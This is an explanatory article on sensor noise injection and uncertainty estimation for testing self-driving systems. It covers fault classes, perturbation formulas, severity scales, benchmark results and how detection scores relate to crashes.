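# Sensor noise injection and uncertainty estimation for robust self-driving systems

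## How a self-driving system senses the road and what can surprise it

A self-driving system is the set of sensors, computers and software that steers, accelerates and brakes a road vehicle. Much of the software consists of neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour comes from training examples instead of hand-written rules. They can fail when the road or the sensor data differs from those examples.

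Sensor noise injection and uncertainty estimation are two ways to prepare for that. In noise injection, engineers test or train the system on perturbed sensor data. A perturbation is a deliberate change to the data, such as added noise, blur, missing laser returns or delay, and its severity is its strength on a stated scale. In uncertainty estimation, the system estimates how far to trust its own output. The estimate is useful only if it affects what the vehicle does, so engineers pair it with a fallback. When the estimate gets worse, the vehicle slows down, switches to a simpler controller, stops or calls a person.

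### From the sensors to the brakes

A self-driving car travelling at 30 miles per hour towards a lorry stopped in its lane can sense it with a camera, lidar and radar. The camera records the colour and texture that make the lorry recognisable, but its distance can only be estimated geometrically. Lidar sends out laser pulses and, in the common design, times their return to produce a cloud of points at accurately measured distances. Radar sends out radio waves and measures range, speed and angle. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) sets out the weaknesses of each. Glare, bad weather and sudden changes of light spoil camera images. Fog and rain scatter lidar pulses, and some surfaces absorb them. Radar works well in darkness and bad weather, but its waves can bounce between surfaces and produce "ghost" objects.

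In a modular system, separate programs then process the data in sequence. Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, lists five stages: sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control. Perception turns the raw data into a list of objects, each with a position, size and class, such as a lorry 60 metres ahead. Prediction estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds, in this case that the lorry will stay still. Planning computes a path and speed, here one that stops the car behind the lorry. Control turns the plan into brake pressure and steering angle.

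The planner works only from the object list. *PEM* (Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues, 2023) describes sensing and perception as turning the true world $W$ into a perceived world $\tilde{W}$, usually a noisy copy, from which the driving policy computes its response. If a lorry is missing from $\tilde{W}$, the planner will not brake for it. But many perception errors do no harm. Piazzoni and colleagues count an error as critical only if it leads to unsafe behaviour, and the car can still stop behind a lorry that perception labels as a bus.

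Errors also cost time, and time is distance. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, give the stopping distance in metres as

$$d = \frac{s\,r}{3.6} + \frac{s^2}{250\,f}$$

where $s$ is the speed in kilometres per hour, $r$ the reaction time in seconds and $f$ the friction coefficient of the road. At 30 miles per hour with a one-second reaction, the car needs about 26 metres on dry asphalt ($f = 0.75$) and about 51 metres on wet asphalt ($f = 0.25$). Each further second that perception takes to register the lorry adds another 13.4 metres, wet or dry.

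An end-to-end driving model replaces most of this sequence with one neural network, which turns sensor data into a planned path or control commands. Engineers use this design partly because separate modules lose information. Kapse notes that an object detector typically passes on a box and a class label and drops the rest of the scene, and *Continuous Actions from Discrete Minds* (2026) adds that errors accumulate from one module to the next. But engineers find it much harder to trace an end-to-end model's bad decisions to their source.

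Engineers train the steps of an end-to-end driving model together, towards the final driving behaviour. Many current models still contain recognisable intermediate steps, such as maps or object tokens, as Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. A driving VLA (vision-language-action model) is an end-to-end driving model built on a large vision-language model, a network trained on images and text together. It brings general knowledge about the world and can put reasons into words, though Guan and colleagues list a mismatch between explanation and action among its risks. *MOJITO* (2026) notes that VLA methods still pass compressed features to a separate planner, so perception and planning remain partly separate.

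Anyone running noise tests on a modular system can follow a perturbation from the object list to the planned path, but with an end-to-end model, the path may be the only thing they can check.

### Three kinds of surprise

A stone that cracks a camera's lens leaves the car with a faulty sensor. The safety standard ISO 26262, which Possenti and colleagues follow, calls the abnormal condition a fault, the resulting wrong value an error, and the loss of intended behaviour a failure. In *Generating camera failures as a class of physics-based adversarial examples*, Prabhakar, Girnar and Kusari (2024) write that sudden heat or pressure inside the camera can also crack the lens, and that such abrupt failures are hard to detect. A second camera does not necessarily help. In *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (2020), detectors that combine images from two cameras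 lost much of their performance when only one camera failed.

Fog or a low sun behind a lorry can make a camera's data poor even when every component works as intended. The sensor is then degraded but working. Vassilev and colleagues tested five image-recognition networks on stop signs, mostly in simulation, and found that poor light from fog and low sun reduced their performance more than any other condition in the study.

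Finally, a scene can be unfamiliar, as when the lorry lies on its side across the lane on a clear, dry day. The sensor data is excellent, but if the training images showed only upright lorries, the pale rectangle of the lorry's roof may match nothing the network learned to treat as an obstacle. Vassilev and colleagues say that unfamiliar objects can lead to unpredictable and dangerous behaviour. The only remedy they know of is training data that covers every possible road condition, and they doubt that anyone can collect it.

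Safety rules usually divide these cases by whether something has malfunctioned. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, makes this distinction, and fog and missed detections both count as hazards that arise without a fault. For noise injection, though, fog belongs in the same group as the cracked lens, and the overturned lorry belongs in a separate one.

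Some notation makes the reason plain. Write $s$ for the scene and $x$ for the sensor data it produces. The training data then follows

$$p(s, x) = p(s)\,p(x \mid s)$$

where $p(s)$ is how often each scene occurs and $p(x \mid s)$ is how that scene comes out in the data. A distribution shift is a difference between the situations in the training data and those the system meets in use, and it can enter through either factor. Noise injection takes a recorded scene and changes $x$ while $s$ stays the same, so it acts on $p(x \mid s)$. That is where a cracked lens belongs, and most of fog. Prabhakar and colleagues, for instance, simulated how a fracture spreads through glass and laid the resulting pattern over ordinary photographs. The overturned lorry is a change in $p(s)$. If no recording contains one, no amount of blur or static will produce one.

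Sensor noise and unfamiliar scenes overlap somewhat. Real fog also changes the scene, because other drivers slow down and the road gets wet, and adding artificial fog to a clear-weather recording doesn't reproduce these changes. Noise injection might also help indirectly with an unfamiliar scene such as the lorry. A network trained on perturbed images may come to depend less on fine detail, and a noise test exercises the same alarm and fallback that an unfamiliar scene would require. The procedure guarantees neither benefit.

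### Two kinds of uncertainty and two kinds of test

Fog and the overturned lorry also cause different kinds of uncertainty. Fog causes aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the data and which more training data would not remove. In thick enough fog, the same grey image fits both an empty lane and a blocked one. The lorry causes epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what the model has not learned. More training data could remove it, and a few thousand pictures of overturned lorries would help a lot. A cracked lens tends to raise both kinds, since the crack hides part of the scene and adds patterns that the training data lacked. An estimate that captures only aleatoric uncertainty can therefore stay low in front of the overturned lorry, when a high value would be most useful.

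The measured effect of injected noise depends on how engineers test the system. In an open-loop test, they play back recorded data, and the system's decisions do not change what comes next. Suppose the recording shows a human driver braking behind a stopped lorry, and the engineers blur the images. If the model plans to brake half a second late, its score drops slightly, but the next frame still shows the view from the car that the human braked on time. In a closed-loop test, in a simulator or on a track, the system controls the car, so braking late brings it closer to the lorry in the frames that follow.

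Guan and colleagues describe how small driving errors can grow. A model that strays from the behaviour of the human drivers it learned from can reach situations that are rare in its training data, where it makes further errors, until it leaves the route or crashes. A car can therefore cause a distribution shift by its own driving, and an open-loop test cannot measure whether it recovers. Closed-loop simulation can, but it takes a lot of computation and simulated images differ from real ones. Some benchmarks combine features of both approaches. NAVSIM, for example, scores a planned path against real recordings without letting other traffic react, so it can run many tests on real sensor data but cannot test how the car and other traffic respond to each other.

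### Who must act when the system cannot

A self-driving system only has to work within its operational design domain, the set of roads, weather, speeds and hours for which its makers designed it. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) summarises draft global rules that require a manufacturer to describe the domain's geographic limits, road types, weather, lighting and traffic. A UN forum approved the first global rules in June 2026 (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). A manufacturer can exclude dense fog from the domain if the car can detect when it arrives, but cannot exclude overturned lorries, because they turn up on roads that are otherwise well inside the domain.

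The engineering body SAE grades automation from level 0 to level 5. The most important difference for safety is who has to act when the system cannot continue. The table combines the accounts in *Validation Frameworks for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Concas, Nurminen and colleagues, 2020) and from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA.

| SAE level | Who drives | Who must act when the system cannot |
|---|---|---|
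| 0 to 2 (driver assistance) | The driver, with help from the system | The driver, who watches the road throughout |
| 3 | The system, under set conditions | The driver, when the system asks |
| 4 | The system, within a limited domain | The system |
| 5 | The system, on all roads | The system |

At level 2, the human driver is always the fallback. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) leaves responsibility with the driver throughout, though its introduction acknowledges that drivers are likely to supervise the system less closely the better it works. At levels 4 and 5, the vehicle itself has to reach a minimal risk condition, which is a stable state, usually a stop, that reduces the risk of a crash. The term in the UN rules of 2026 is "mitigated risk condition". Under the European regulation, a remote operator may help only in ways such as requesting a stop or confirming a manoeuvre, and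 may not drive.

### From perturbation to fallback

Engineers first perturb sensor data to find out where the driving system fails, then train it on perturbed data so that it fails less often. Because some failures remain, the system also estimates its uncertainty on the road. A runtime monitor, which watches the driving system in use, raises an alarm when failure looks likely, and the alarm triggers the fallback. Piazzoni and colleagues describe the intended effect as a vehicle that slows and drives more defensively as perception becomes less certain. According to the stopping formula, slowing from 30 to 20 miles per hour on wet asphalt cuts the stopping distance from about 51 metres to about 26, roughly what the car needed at 30 on a dry road.

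A mistake at any stage can undermine the others. If engineers inject uniform pixel noise and the lens then cracks, they have trained the network and tuned the alarm for the wrong problem. A network trained to make confident predictions on foggy images may still make them when fog hides the lorry completely. If the uncertainty estimate stays low when the overturned lorry is ahead, the monitor won't raise an alarm. Even with a good estimate, a threshold set too high will miss failures, and one set too low will cause false alarms, where no failure would have followed. The car then brakes unnecessarily, and passengers or operators stop taking the alarms seriously.

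A backup controller that uses the same cracked camera as the main system has the same blind spot. Where a vehicle should stop depends on the fault and the road. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* suggests the hard shoulder for a car with a minor sensor fault on a highway, and an immediate halt for a slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward lidar. An immediate halt would leave the highway car in fast traffic, while continuing would mean the shuttle drives without its forward lidar.

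Each step that can fail reduces the car's protection further. Suppose, for illustration, that the uncertainty estimate rises in 90 per cent of the dangerous moments that training has not prevented, the alarm comes in time in 90 per cent of those, and the fallback works in 90 per cent of the cases where the alarm is in time. The car is then protected in about 73 per cent of the dangerous moments. Raising the first figure to 99 per cent and leaving the others unchanged increases the total to only about 80 per cent.

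## Choosing the perturbations and their strength

A noise-injection test starts from a list of things that can go wrong with the sensors. Testers can draw one from the literature on image recognition, but not every perturbation in it suits driving. Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025), in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, collected 38 kinds of image perturbation and kept 32 after checking by eye that the result was still a valid driving image. They dropped large rotations, for example, because a model's failure on an upside-down road is irrelevant to real driving. Some of the 32, such as black zigzag lines drawn across the picture, still have no obvious cause in a real camera.

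### Five classes of fault

Possenti and colleagues sort the faults of cameras, lidars and radars into five classes by origin and publish a toolkit that imitates them with 94 routines (41 for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar).

| Class | Camera example | Lidar example |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware: damage or ageing inside the sensor | A broken lens adds cracks and bends the light around them | A failing light detector misses some returns and reports points that do not exist |
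| Environmental: weather, dirt, glare or interference | Mud on the protective window covers part of the view | Fog weakens the returns and shortens the range |
| Calibration: wrong settings for geometry or colour | Uncorrected lens distortion bends straight lines | A shifted mount rotates the whole point cloud relative to the car |
| Software: errors in the sensor's own firmware | The lower half of the image never arrives | A faulty filter discards every return within a band of distances |
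| Combined ("synergistic"): several causes interacting | Moisture gets in through a cracked lens and condenses | An unsteady scanner in fog loses a whole sector and records false points near the car |

Image-recognition tests mostly cover the first two classes. Calibration and software faults are easy to overlook because the data can look normal. In the toolkit, a camera whose driver has crashed keeps delivering its last good image, which may show an empty lane after something has entered it. A rotated lidar still produces a clean point cloud, and the error shows only in a comparison with another sensor's data. Adding pixel noise will not reproduce either fault.

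Faults also have a pattern in time, so the toolkit injects them in bursts of consecutive frames. A crack keeps its shape throughout a burst, while transient faults get a new random pattern in every frame. Redrawing the crack in each frame would make the test too easy for any model that compares successive frames, since the model could recover from one frame what the crack hid in another. The toolkit applies at most one entry from its list to each frame, so it cannot find a harmful combination that isn't already on the list.

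### The common perturbations as formulas

Write $x$ for the clean sensor data, as before, and $\tilde{x}$ for the perturbed data. Additive Gaussian noise changes each pixel $i$ by an independent random amount:

$$\tilde{x}_i = x_i + n_i, \qquad n_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, $\sigma = 0.1$ means a typical change of a tenth of the full range. Testers then clip any value that falls outside the scale. This kind of noise can appear in poor light.

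Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, an operation called convolution:

$$\tilde{x}(u,v) = \sum_{i,j} k(i,j)\, x(u-i,\, v-j)$$

The weights $k$, known as the kernel, add up to 1. A disc-shaped kernel imitates an out-of-focus lens, and a short line-shaped one imitates motion blur. A larger kernel gives a stronger blur.

Fog needs the distance $d$ to whatever each pixel shows. In the standard optical model, which *Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data* (2019) uses, the camera receives a mixture of the scene and the fog's own brightness $A$:

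$$\tilde{x} = x\,t + A(1-t), \qquad t = e^{-\beta d}$$

Here $t$ is the share of the scene's light that gets through the fog, and a larger $\beta$ means denser fog. A laser pulse crosses the fog twice, so a lidar return from range $R$ keeps a fraction $e^{-2\alpha R}$ of its clear-air strength, where $\alpha$ is the fog's attenuation coefficient for the laser. *FogDrive* (2026), a synthetic driving dataset, applies both effects. Where light scattered back by the fog is stronger than the weakened return, *FogDrive* also replaces the true point with a false one closer to the car.

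In FogDrive's lightest fog, with a visibility of about 165 metres, the lorry 60 metres ahead has about 34 per cent of its clear-air contrast in the camera image. In the densest fog, with a visibility of about 50 metres, it has 2.7 per cent. If the fog attenuates the laser at the same rate as visible light, the lidar return falls to about 11 per cent of its clear-air strength in the lightest fog and 0.08 per cent in the densest.

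To simulate random loss of lidar returns, the tester deletes each point independently with probability $p$, so a cloud of $N$ points keeps about $N(1-p)$. The pattern of deletions matters as much as their number. If a lorry produces 200 points and $p$ is 0.6, about 80 remain, scattered over its whole outline. Dirt on the sensor's window can remove the same number in one block, leaving points on less than half of the lorry.

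A timestamp delay of $d$ frames delivers old data as if it were new:

$$\tilde{x}_\tau = x_{\tau-d}$$

The toolkit uses delays of 1, 2, 4 and 8 frames, which is 0.1 to 0.8 seconds for a camera or lidar running at 10 frames per second. When the car is travelling at 30 miles per hour, the longest delay makes a stopped lorry appear 10.7 metres farther away than it is.

A mounting error rotates every point $p$ around the sensor. For yaw, the rotation about the vertical axis,

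$$\tilde{p} = R(\theta)\,p, \qquad \lVert \tilde{p} - p \rVert = 2r\sin(\theta/2) \approx r\theta$$

where $R(\theta)$ is the rotation matrix, $r$ is the horizontal distance from the sensor and $\theta$ is in radians. One degree is 0.01745 radians, so an object 50 metres away shifts sideways by about 0.87 metres, roughly half the width of a small car. That can be enough to move a vehicle parked at the roadside into the lane, or a vehicle in the lane partly out of it. At 5 metres the shift is under 9 centimetres, so a check against nearby objects could easily miss it.

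### What a severity level means

The practice of grading perturbations from 1 to 5 comes largely from ImageNet-C, a benchmark introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019). Hendrycks and Dietterich took a standard collection of labelled photographs and applied 15 kinds of perturbation, which they called "corruptions", including noise, blur, snow and compression, at five severities each. They used several levels because the same kind of noise can be harmless or destructive depending on its strength. They also fixed the set in advance so that researchers could not pick the perturbations their own model handled well.

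Level 3 fog and level 3 noise are not equally hard, and the scoring formula corrects for this. For a model $f$ and a corruption $c$, with $E_{s,c}$ the error rate at severity $s$, the corruption error is

$$\mathrm{CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{f}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}}$$

The baseline is AlexNet, an early image-recognition network. A score of 0.75 means the tested model made three-quarters as many errors as AlexNet on the same images. Scoring against AlexNet makes the scores for different corruptions easier to compare, but the levels still have no physical unit.

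Matching the levels by how much they change the image doesn't solve the problem either. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (Zhang, Prasse and colleagues, 2026) used two standard measures of image similarity to calibrate five severity levels, and tested three image classifiers. At level 5, accuracy fell from 70–75 per cent on clean images to 5–9 per cent under Gaussian noise, but only to 47–54 per cent when patches of the image were masked.

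Researchers disagree about where the scale should stop. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out level 5 of ImageNet-C because the target object is often no longer visible. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues use only level 3 in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) because they consider level 1 too weak and level 5 too strong. Lambertenghi and colleagues increased each perturbation until they could no longer understand the scene, took the setting just before that as the maximum, and divided the range into five equal steps. These limits make sense for testing recognition, but a driving system also has to respond sensibly when it can't see at all, so a test of its alarm and fallback should include images that nobody could interpret.

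A better scale has units. For fog, the natural one is visibility, the distance at which an object's contrast falls to a stated fraction $c$ of its clear-air value:

$$V = \frac{-\ln c}{\beta}$$

*Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (2017) introduced Foggy Cityscapes, a set of street images in five versions, each with a constant $\beta$ and therefore a constant visibility. Testers also have to state the fraction they use to define visibility. FogDrive uses 5 per cent and Possenti and colleagues use 2 per cent, so fog with $\beta = 0.06$ per metre has a visibility of 50 metres by the first definition and 65 metres by the second.

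The strength of small lidar perturbations can be set from the sensor's manual. In *Evaluating the Robustness of LiDAR-based 3D Obstacles Detection*, Pham, Yang and Yang (2024) moved points by at most 2 centimetres and removed one point in 10,000, taking both figures from specifications for working sensors. Even the 2-centimetre shifts changed the number of detected obstacles by up to 17.5 per cent, so a severity scale that starts with visible damage would miss errors that affect detection. Their figure for dark paint, a loss of 60 per cent of the points on an object, is less certain. They took it from an earlier study and call it an assumption because they could not find measurements for each colour and material.

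For most hardware faults, testers have nothing comparable. Possenti and colleagues grade their faults from mild to extreme, but they chose most of the settings by judgement and have not checked any against damaged sensors. They advise readers to treat the results as evidence of sensitivity, not as safety figures. A tester can use the toolkit to find out which of two models copes with more lens damage, but not to find out how badly a real lens must crack before either fails.

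### How far synthetic damage resembles the real thing

Agnihotri and colleagues tested whether a model's performance on synthetic perturbations predicts its performance in real adverse conditions. The models had all been trained on the same street images to label every pixel, and each was scored on synthetic perturbations and on real photographs taken at night and in fog, rain and snow. Across models, the correlation between the average synthetic score and the real score was 0.759, where 1 is perfect.

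The correlation varied widely around this average. It was 0.867 for snow, although the synthetic snow does not look like real snow, and 0.270 between synthetic brightness changes and real night. For fog it was 0.349, which means that scores in synthetic fog account for only about 12 per cent of the variation among models in real fog. Synthetic frost predicted performance in real fog better (0.680) than synthetic fog did. This is probably partly because the synthetic fog, taken from ImageNet-C, is a random cloud pattern laid over a photograph without using any depth information.

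Even the high correlations only help developers rank models. The correlation could be perfect even if every model lost twice as much accuracy in real snow as in synthetic snow, so deciding whether a car is safe in snow requires recordings of real snow.

Fog models that use distance produce visible artefacts when the distances are inaccurate, as the 2019 fog study found in Foggy Cityscapes. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) reports that there is no established standard for lidar fog models, and that one lightweight model was designed to reproduce measurements from a 30-metre fog chamber, which is half the distance to the lorry. *Fog-FWL* (2026) points out that earlier models assume the same fog along every laser ray, so they cannot reproduce a patch of fog in front of one object.

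The perturbations also have to be consistent across sensors. FogDrive leaves its radar data unchanged because the radar's wavelength, about 4 millimetres, is so much larger than a fog droplet that fog hardly weakens the signal. Degrading all three sensors equally would remove radar's real advantage in fog. *S2R-Bench* (2025) compares real and simulated snow, fog and brightness changes for cameras, lidar and radar. Testers need this kind of data to check their perturbations.

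### Where the damage falls in the image

Low sun or a splash of mud usually spoils one part of one camera's view, but most benchmarks perturb the whole frame. *Hidden Hazards* (Guo and Song, 2026) introduces the HIDE benchmark to test how much the perturbation's position matters.

The 691 scenes come from 80 drives in Singapore and Boston in nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives. Each scene was selected because a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist was within 35 metres and close to the path that the human driver went on to take. The nearest hazard was a car in 429 scenes and a pedestrian in 170, at a median distance of 18.8 metres.

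In each scene, glare or a dark, blurred patch imitating dirt covered either the hazard or an area at the same height on the far side of the same image. The two versions had the same severity, so they differed mainly in whether the model could see the hazard. At severity 3, the patch covered about a third of the frame. Fog, rain and overexposure at a tunnel exit affected the whole view.

The open-loop test covered three driving VLAs. AutoVLA and Qwen-Drive plan five seconds ahead using four successive frames from three cameras. Impromptu-VLA plans three seconds ahead using one front image and a text description of the car's recent motion. A plan counted as a collision if the car's outline, moved along the planned path, overlapped a hazard's recorded position at the same moment. The human drivers' paths produced no collisions.

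The table gives the change in collision rate, in percentage points, compared with the same scenes without perturbation. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

| Perturbation | AutoVLA (16.1% when clean) | Qwen-Drive (2.4% when clean) |
|---|---|---|
| Dirt over the hazard, severity 3 | +4.8* | +0.6 |
| Dirt elsewhere, severity 3 | +0.7 | −0.1 |
| Glare over the hazard, severity 5 | +4.8* | +0.7 |
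| Glare elsewhere, severity 3 | −0.4 | +2.8* |
| Fog over the whole view, severity 4 | +4.1* | +8.7* |

For AutoVLA, the effect depended almost entirely on the perturbation's position. Glare covering the hazard added 3.8 points at severity 3, the level also used for the comparison elsewhere in the image, while two runs on clean images differed by only 0.1 points. AutoVLA apparently treated a blocked view as an empty road. Of the 39 plans that collided only when dirt hid the hazard, 92.3 per cent went farther than the plan for the clean image, and the average increase across all 39 was 5.4 metres.

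Qwen-Drive shortened its plan by about 1.1 metres when dirt covered the hazard, which is closer to what a careful driver would do. Impromptu-VLA had no collisions in its 134 scenes, but it planned to go 0.17 metres farther with dirt over the hazard than with dirt elsewhere.

Guo and Song conclude that perturbations away from the hazard have little effect on safety, but in their results, glare elsewhere in the image made Qwen-Drive go farther and raised its collision rate by 2.8 points. Qwen-Drive's two glare conditions also differ in severity (5 over the hazard and 3 elsewhere), so the dirt comparison is sounder.

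These results show how whole-image perturbations can mislead testers. When fog raises AutoVLA's collision rate, a tester can't tell whether the model handles degraded images poorly or the fog hid the car ahead. The first problem requires better training, while the second requires a model that slows down when its view is blocked. Small patches in random positions usually miss the hazard, so their average effect can be too small to notice. If one patch in ten covered the hazard, AutoVLA's figures for dirt would give an average increase of about 1.1 points, which a tester might well dismiss as noise.

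HIDE has limits as a measure of danger. In 96.3 per cent of the clean scenes that ended in a collision, contact came after the first three seconds, by which time a real car would have replanned many times. Within the first three seconds, hiding the hazard behind dirt made no significant difference. The car was also standing still in 247 of the 688 scenes used for AutoVLA. These scenes account for about 92 of its 111 collisions on clean images, and about 20 of the net 33 collisions added by putting dirt over the hazard. The benchmark therefore largely measures whether a stationary car would set off towards something it cannot see, and is less useful for judging braking for a lorry at 30 miles per hour.

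The position of the dirt also mattered at night. Dirt over the hazard produced 4.4 points more collisions than dirt elsewhere for AutoVLA (1,040 scenes) and 9.0 points more for Qwen-Drive (1,004 scenes), although the dirt was still synthetic. In rain, the difference was not significant for either AutoVLA (186 scenes) or Qwen-Drive (179 scenes). On a separate set of 599 scenes from day, night and rain, fog did not significantly raise either model's collision rate. HIDE also estimates distance from a pixel's height in the image, so its fog levels don't correspond to any visibility in metres.

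Duration mattered as well as position. Severity 5 glare over the hazard raised AutoVLA's collision rate to 20.9 per cent when it affected all four input frames, but to 16.6 per cent when it affected only the latest one, because the earlier frames still showed the hazard. Guo and Song used this finding to design a repair that fills the damaged area, or replaces the whole frame, with the last clean image. In 600 scenes with dirt over the hazard, the repair cut AutoVLA's collision rate from 21.0 to 16.0 per cent. The replacement image was two seconds old, so it could not show a pedestrian who had stepped out since. AutoVLA's four frames span 1.5 seconds, so testing it without any view of the hazard requires a perturbation that lasts at least that long.

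## Running noise-injection tests and reading the results

In a noise-injection campaign, testers compare runs of a driving system with and without a perturbation. They have to decide where in the system to inject it, when to start it, how long to maintain it and what to count afterwards.

### Setting up the runs

Testers first run every scenario clean, because a crash counts against the perturbation only if the system avoided it in the clean run. They also need to know how much two clean runs differ. AutoVLA's two clean runs on HIDE had almost the same collision rate, but timing on a live system varies more. *ADPerf* (2025), which measured delays in driving software, repeated each test five times for that reason.

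Testers can introduce the perturbation at several points in the driving system. In *AVFI*, Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2018) presented an early tool for injecting faults anywhere between the sensors and the controls. They connected it to CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and to a neural network that drove from a single forward-facing camera. The tool intercepts each image from the simulator, alters it and passes it to the network. It can also flip bits in a processor or a control command, delay, drop or reorder the messages between components, and add noise to the network's own weights.

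In a modular system, testers can edit the object list instead of the images. Deleting the lorry from $\tilde{W}$ simulates a missed detection. Adding a lorry to an empty lane simulates a hallucination, an object that perception reports when nothing is there. These tests need few resources and isolate the planner, but the tester has to guess which errors a real sensor fault would cause and how long they would last. Testers can instead put the false object into the sensor data. Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, added ghost points to the live lidar data of a real car. The run ended in a collision at the strongest setting, but the car completed its route at the next strongest.

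Systems that combine sensors need a test for each sensor and further tests that perturb several at once. In *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent*, Rubaiyat, Qin and Alemzadeh (2018) tested openpilot, a driver-assistance system that uses both radar and camera to measure the distance to the vehicle ahead. Its cruise control relies mainly on the radar, so a tester who blurred only the camera might see it keep its distance and wrongly conclude that it tolerates sensor faults. In one of their simulations, faulty radar data made openpilot brake too briefly and then accelerate at the wrong moment, and it hit the vehicle ahead. Other systems are more vulnerable to camera noise. In the simulator tests of *S-RAF* (2024), it did more damage than noise in any other sensor.

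The duration of a perturbation matters because driving software uses past sensor data as well as current data. The tracker that *ADPerf* examined drops an obstacle only after more than a second without a detection, so a half-second perturbation could not make it drop one. On a live car, the perturbation also has to be quick to compute. Lambertenghi and colleagues allowed 33 milliseconds per camera image and 200 per lidar point cloud. Two physically detailed snow models needed 22 and 36 seconds per cloud on average, and the camera fog needed 288 milliseconds per image. The team left all three out of the road tests because computing them would have added an unintended delay.

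Testers then run each scenario twice with the same random seed, the number that fixes the simulated traffic and any random choices inside the model. Write $\Delta_i$ for the difference between the perturbed and the clean outcome in scenario $i$. If both outcomes have standard deviation $\sigma$ and correlation $\rho$, the average difference over $n$ scenarios has variance

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{\Delta}) = \frac{2\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{n}$$

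For unrelated runs, $\rho$ is zero. If pairing raises it to 0.9, a tenth as many runs give the same precision. In a closed-loop test, the pairing weakens over time because surrounding traffic reacts when the perturbed car brakes differently. One seed gives only one sequence of events, so careful testers use several. *SWIFT* (2026), which tested a driving model under delay, used three seeds with 220 routes each.

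Jha and colleagues measure outcomes by the share of missions the car finishes in time, traffic violations per kilometre, accidents per kilometre, and the time from the injection to the first violation. The fallback has to act within that time, so an alarm that takes two seconds is too late if the violation happens after one second.

Delay is one fault that needs a closed-loop test. Jha and colleagues delayed the network's output by up to 30 frames, which was two seconds in their simulator, and violations per kilometre rose significantly. *SWIFT* also tested delay, using Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark in CARLA. The benchmark's driving score, from 0 to 100, combines the share of the route completed with penalties for infractions. The model scored 75.62 with a delay of 100 milliseconds, 50.24 with 500 and 11.32 with 1,000. At the longest delay it succeeded on 0.91 per cent of routes. These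 drops reflect less frequent decisions as well as delay, because the model made each new decision only after the last one had taken effect. With a one-second delay, it decided only once a second.

### Why detection scores and crashes come apart

Many published tests measure only perception, reporting how many objects the system still detects. Lambertenghi and colleagues checked how well such figures predict what happens on the road. They tried 72 camera and lidar perturbations on recorded data, then on the car's own computers, and finally, where computing time allowed, on a Volkswagen Passat. The car drove at 20 kilometres per hour along a public street with parked cars and no lane markings. They tested two driving systems, a small end-to-end network that steered using the camera and a modular system that grouped lidar points into obstacles and planned a path around them.

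In the table, the steering error is the mean squared change in the steering command, and both offline measures are averages over all severities.

| Perturbation | Effect on recorded data | Result on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Raindrops on the camera image | Steering error of 0.80 | Finished at the strongest severity |
| JPEG compression of the camera image | Steering error of 0.35 | Oversteered and failed at the three strongest severities |
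| Lidar points thinned out, one method | 74% of detections kept | Finished at the strongest severity |
| Lidar points thinned out, another method | 97% of detections kept | Collided at two of three severities |
| Impulse noise in the lidar data | 96% of detections kept | Failed at all three severities |

Across all comparable settings, the rank correlation between errors on recorded data and failure on the road was 0.56 for the camera system's steering error and 0.40 for the lidar system's lost detections. The recorded data was therefore somewhat useful for predicting road failures, but poor for identifying the worst perturbations. Some of the mismatch is probably due to chance, because the 119 road runs covered about as many combinations of perturbation and severity, so most combinations were run only once.

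An average detection rate also doesn't show when the losses happen. In the runs that the lidar system completed, it detected at least 94 per cent of the vehicles within 5 metres, but parked cars would disappear for a few frames and then come back. Lambertenghi and colleagues think that this kept the planner from settling on a path. Suppose a lidar produces five point clouds per second and, over 20 seconds, detects an obstacle in 95 of the 100 clouds, a detection rate of 95 per cent. A tracker can bridge the five misses if they are scattered, but if they are consecutive, the obstacle is missing for a whole second, during which a car at 20 kilometres per hour travels 5.6 metres.

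The same kind of gap can stop a car instead of causing a crash. In *ADPerf*, when an obstacle reappeared after the tracker had dropped it, the software treated it as new. Without any history, it predicted the obstacle's path badly and kept replanning, and the car froze.

For steering, the direction of the error matters. Mean squared error is the sum of a squared bias and a variance,

$$\mathrm{MSE} = b^2 + v$$

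and the two have very different effects on the car. Independent errors partly cancel, so their sum over $n$ frames grows with $\sqrt{n}$, while a constant bias grows with $n$. Over ten seconds at 30 frames per second, a pure bias adds up to about 17 times as much as pure random error with the same MSE. Feedback from the camera normally corrects some of this, but only if the network still responds properly to the perturbed view of being off course.

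Many lost detections are also harmless because the car was never going to reach the object, just as HIDE's patches of dirt are harmless when they are away from the hazard.

### Finding the rare dangerous faults

Random injection is a slow way to find dangerous faults. If one fault in 10,000 is dangerous, testers need 10,000 runs on average to find the first. *FaultGene* (Yuan and Kurdahi, 2026) assumes 12 minutes per run for tests on embedded hardware, and at that rate 10,000 runs take 2,000 hours.

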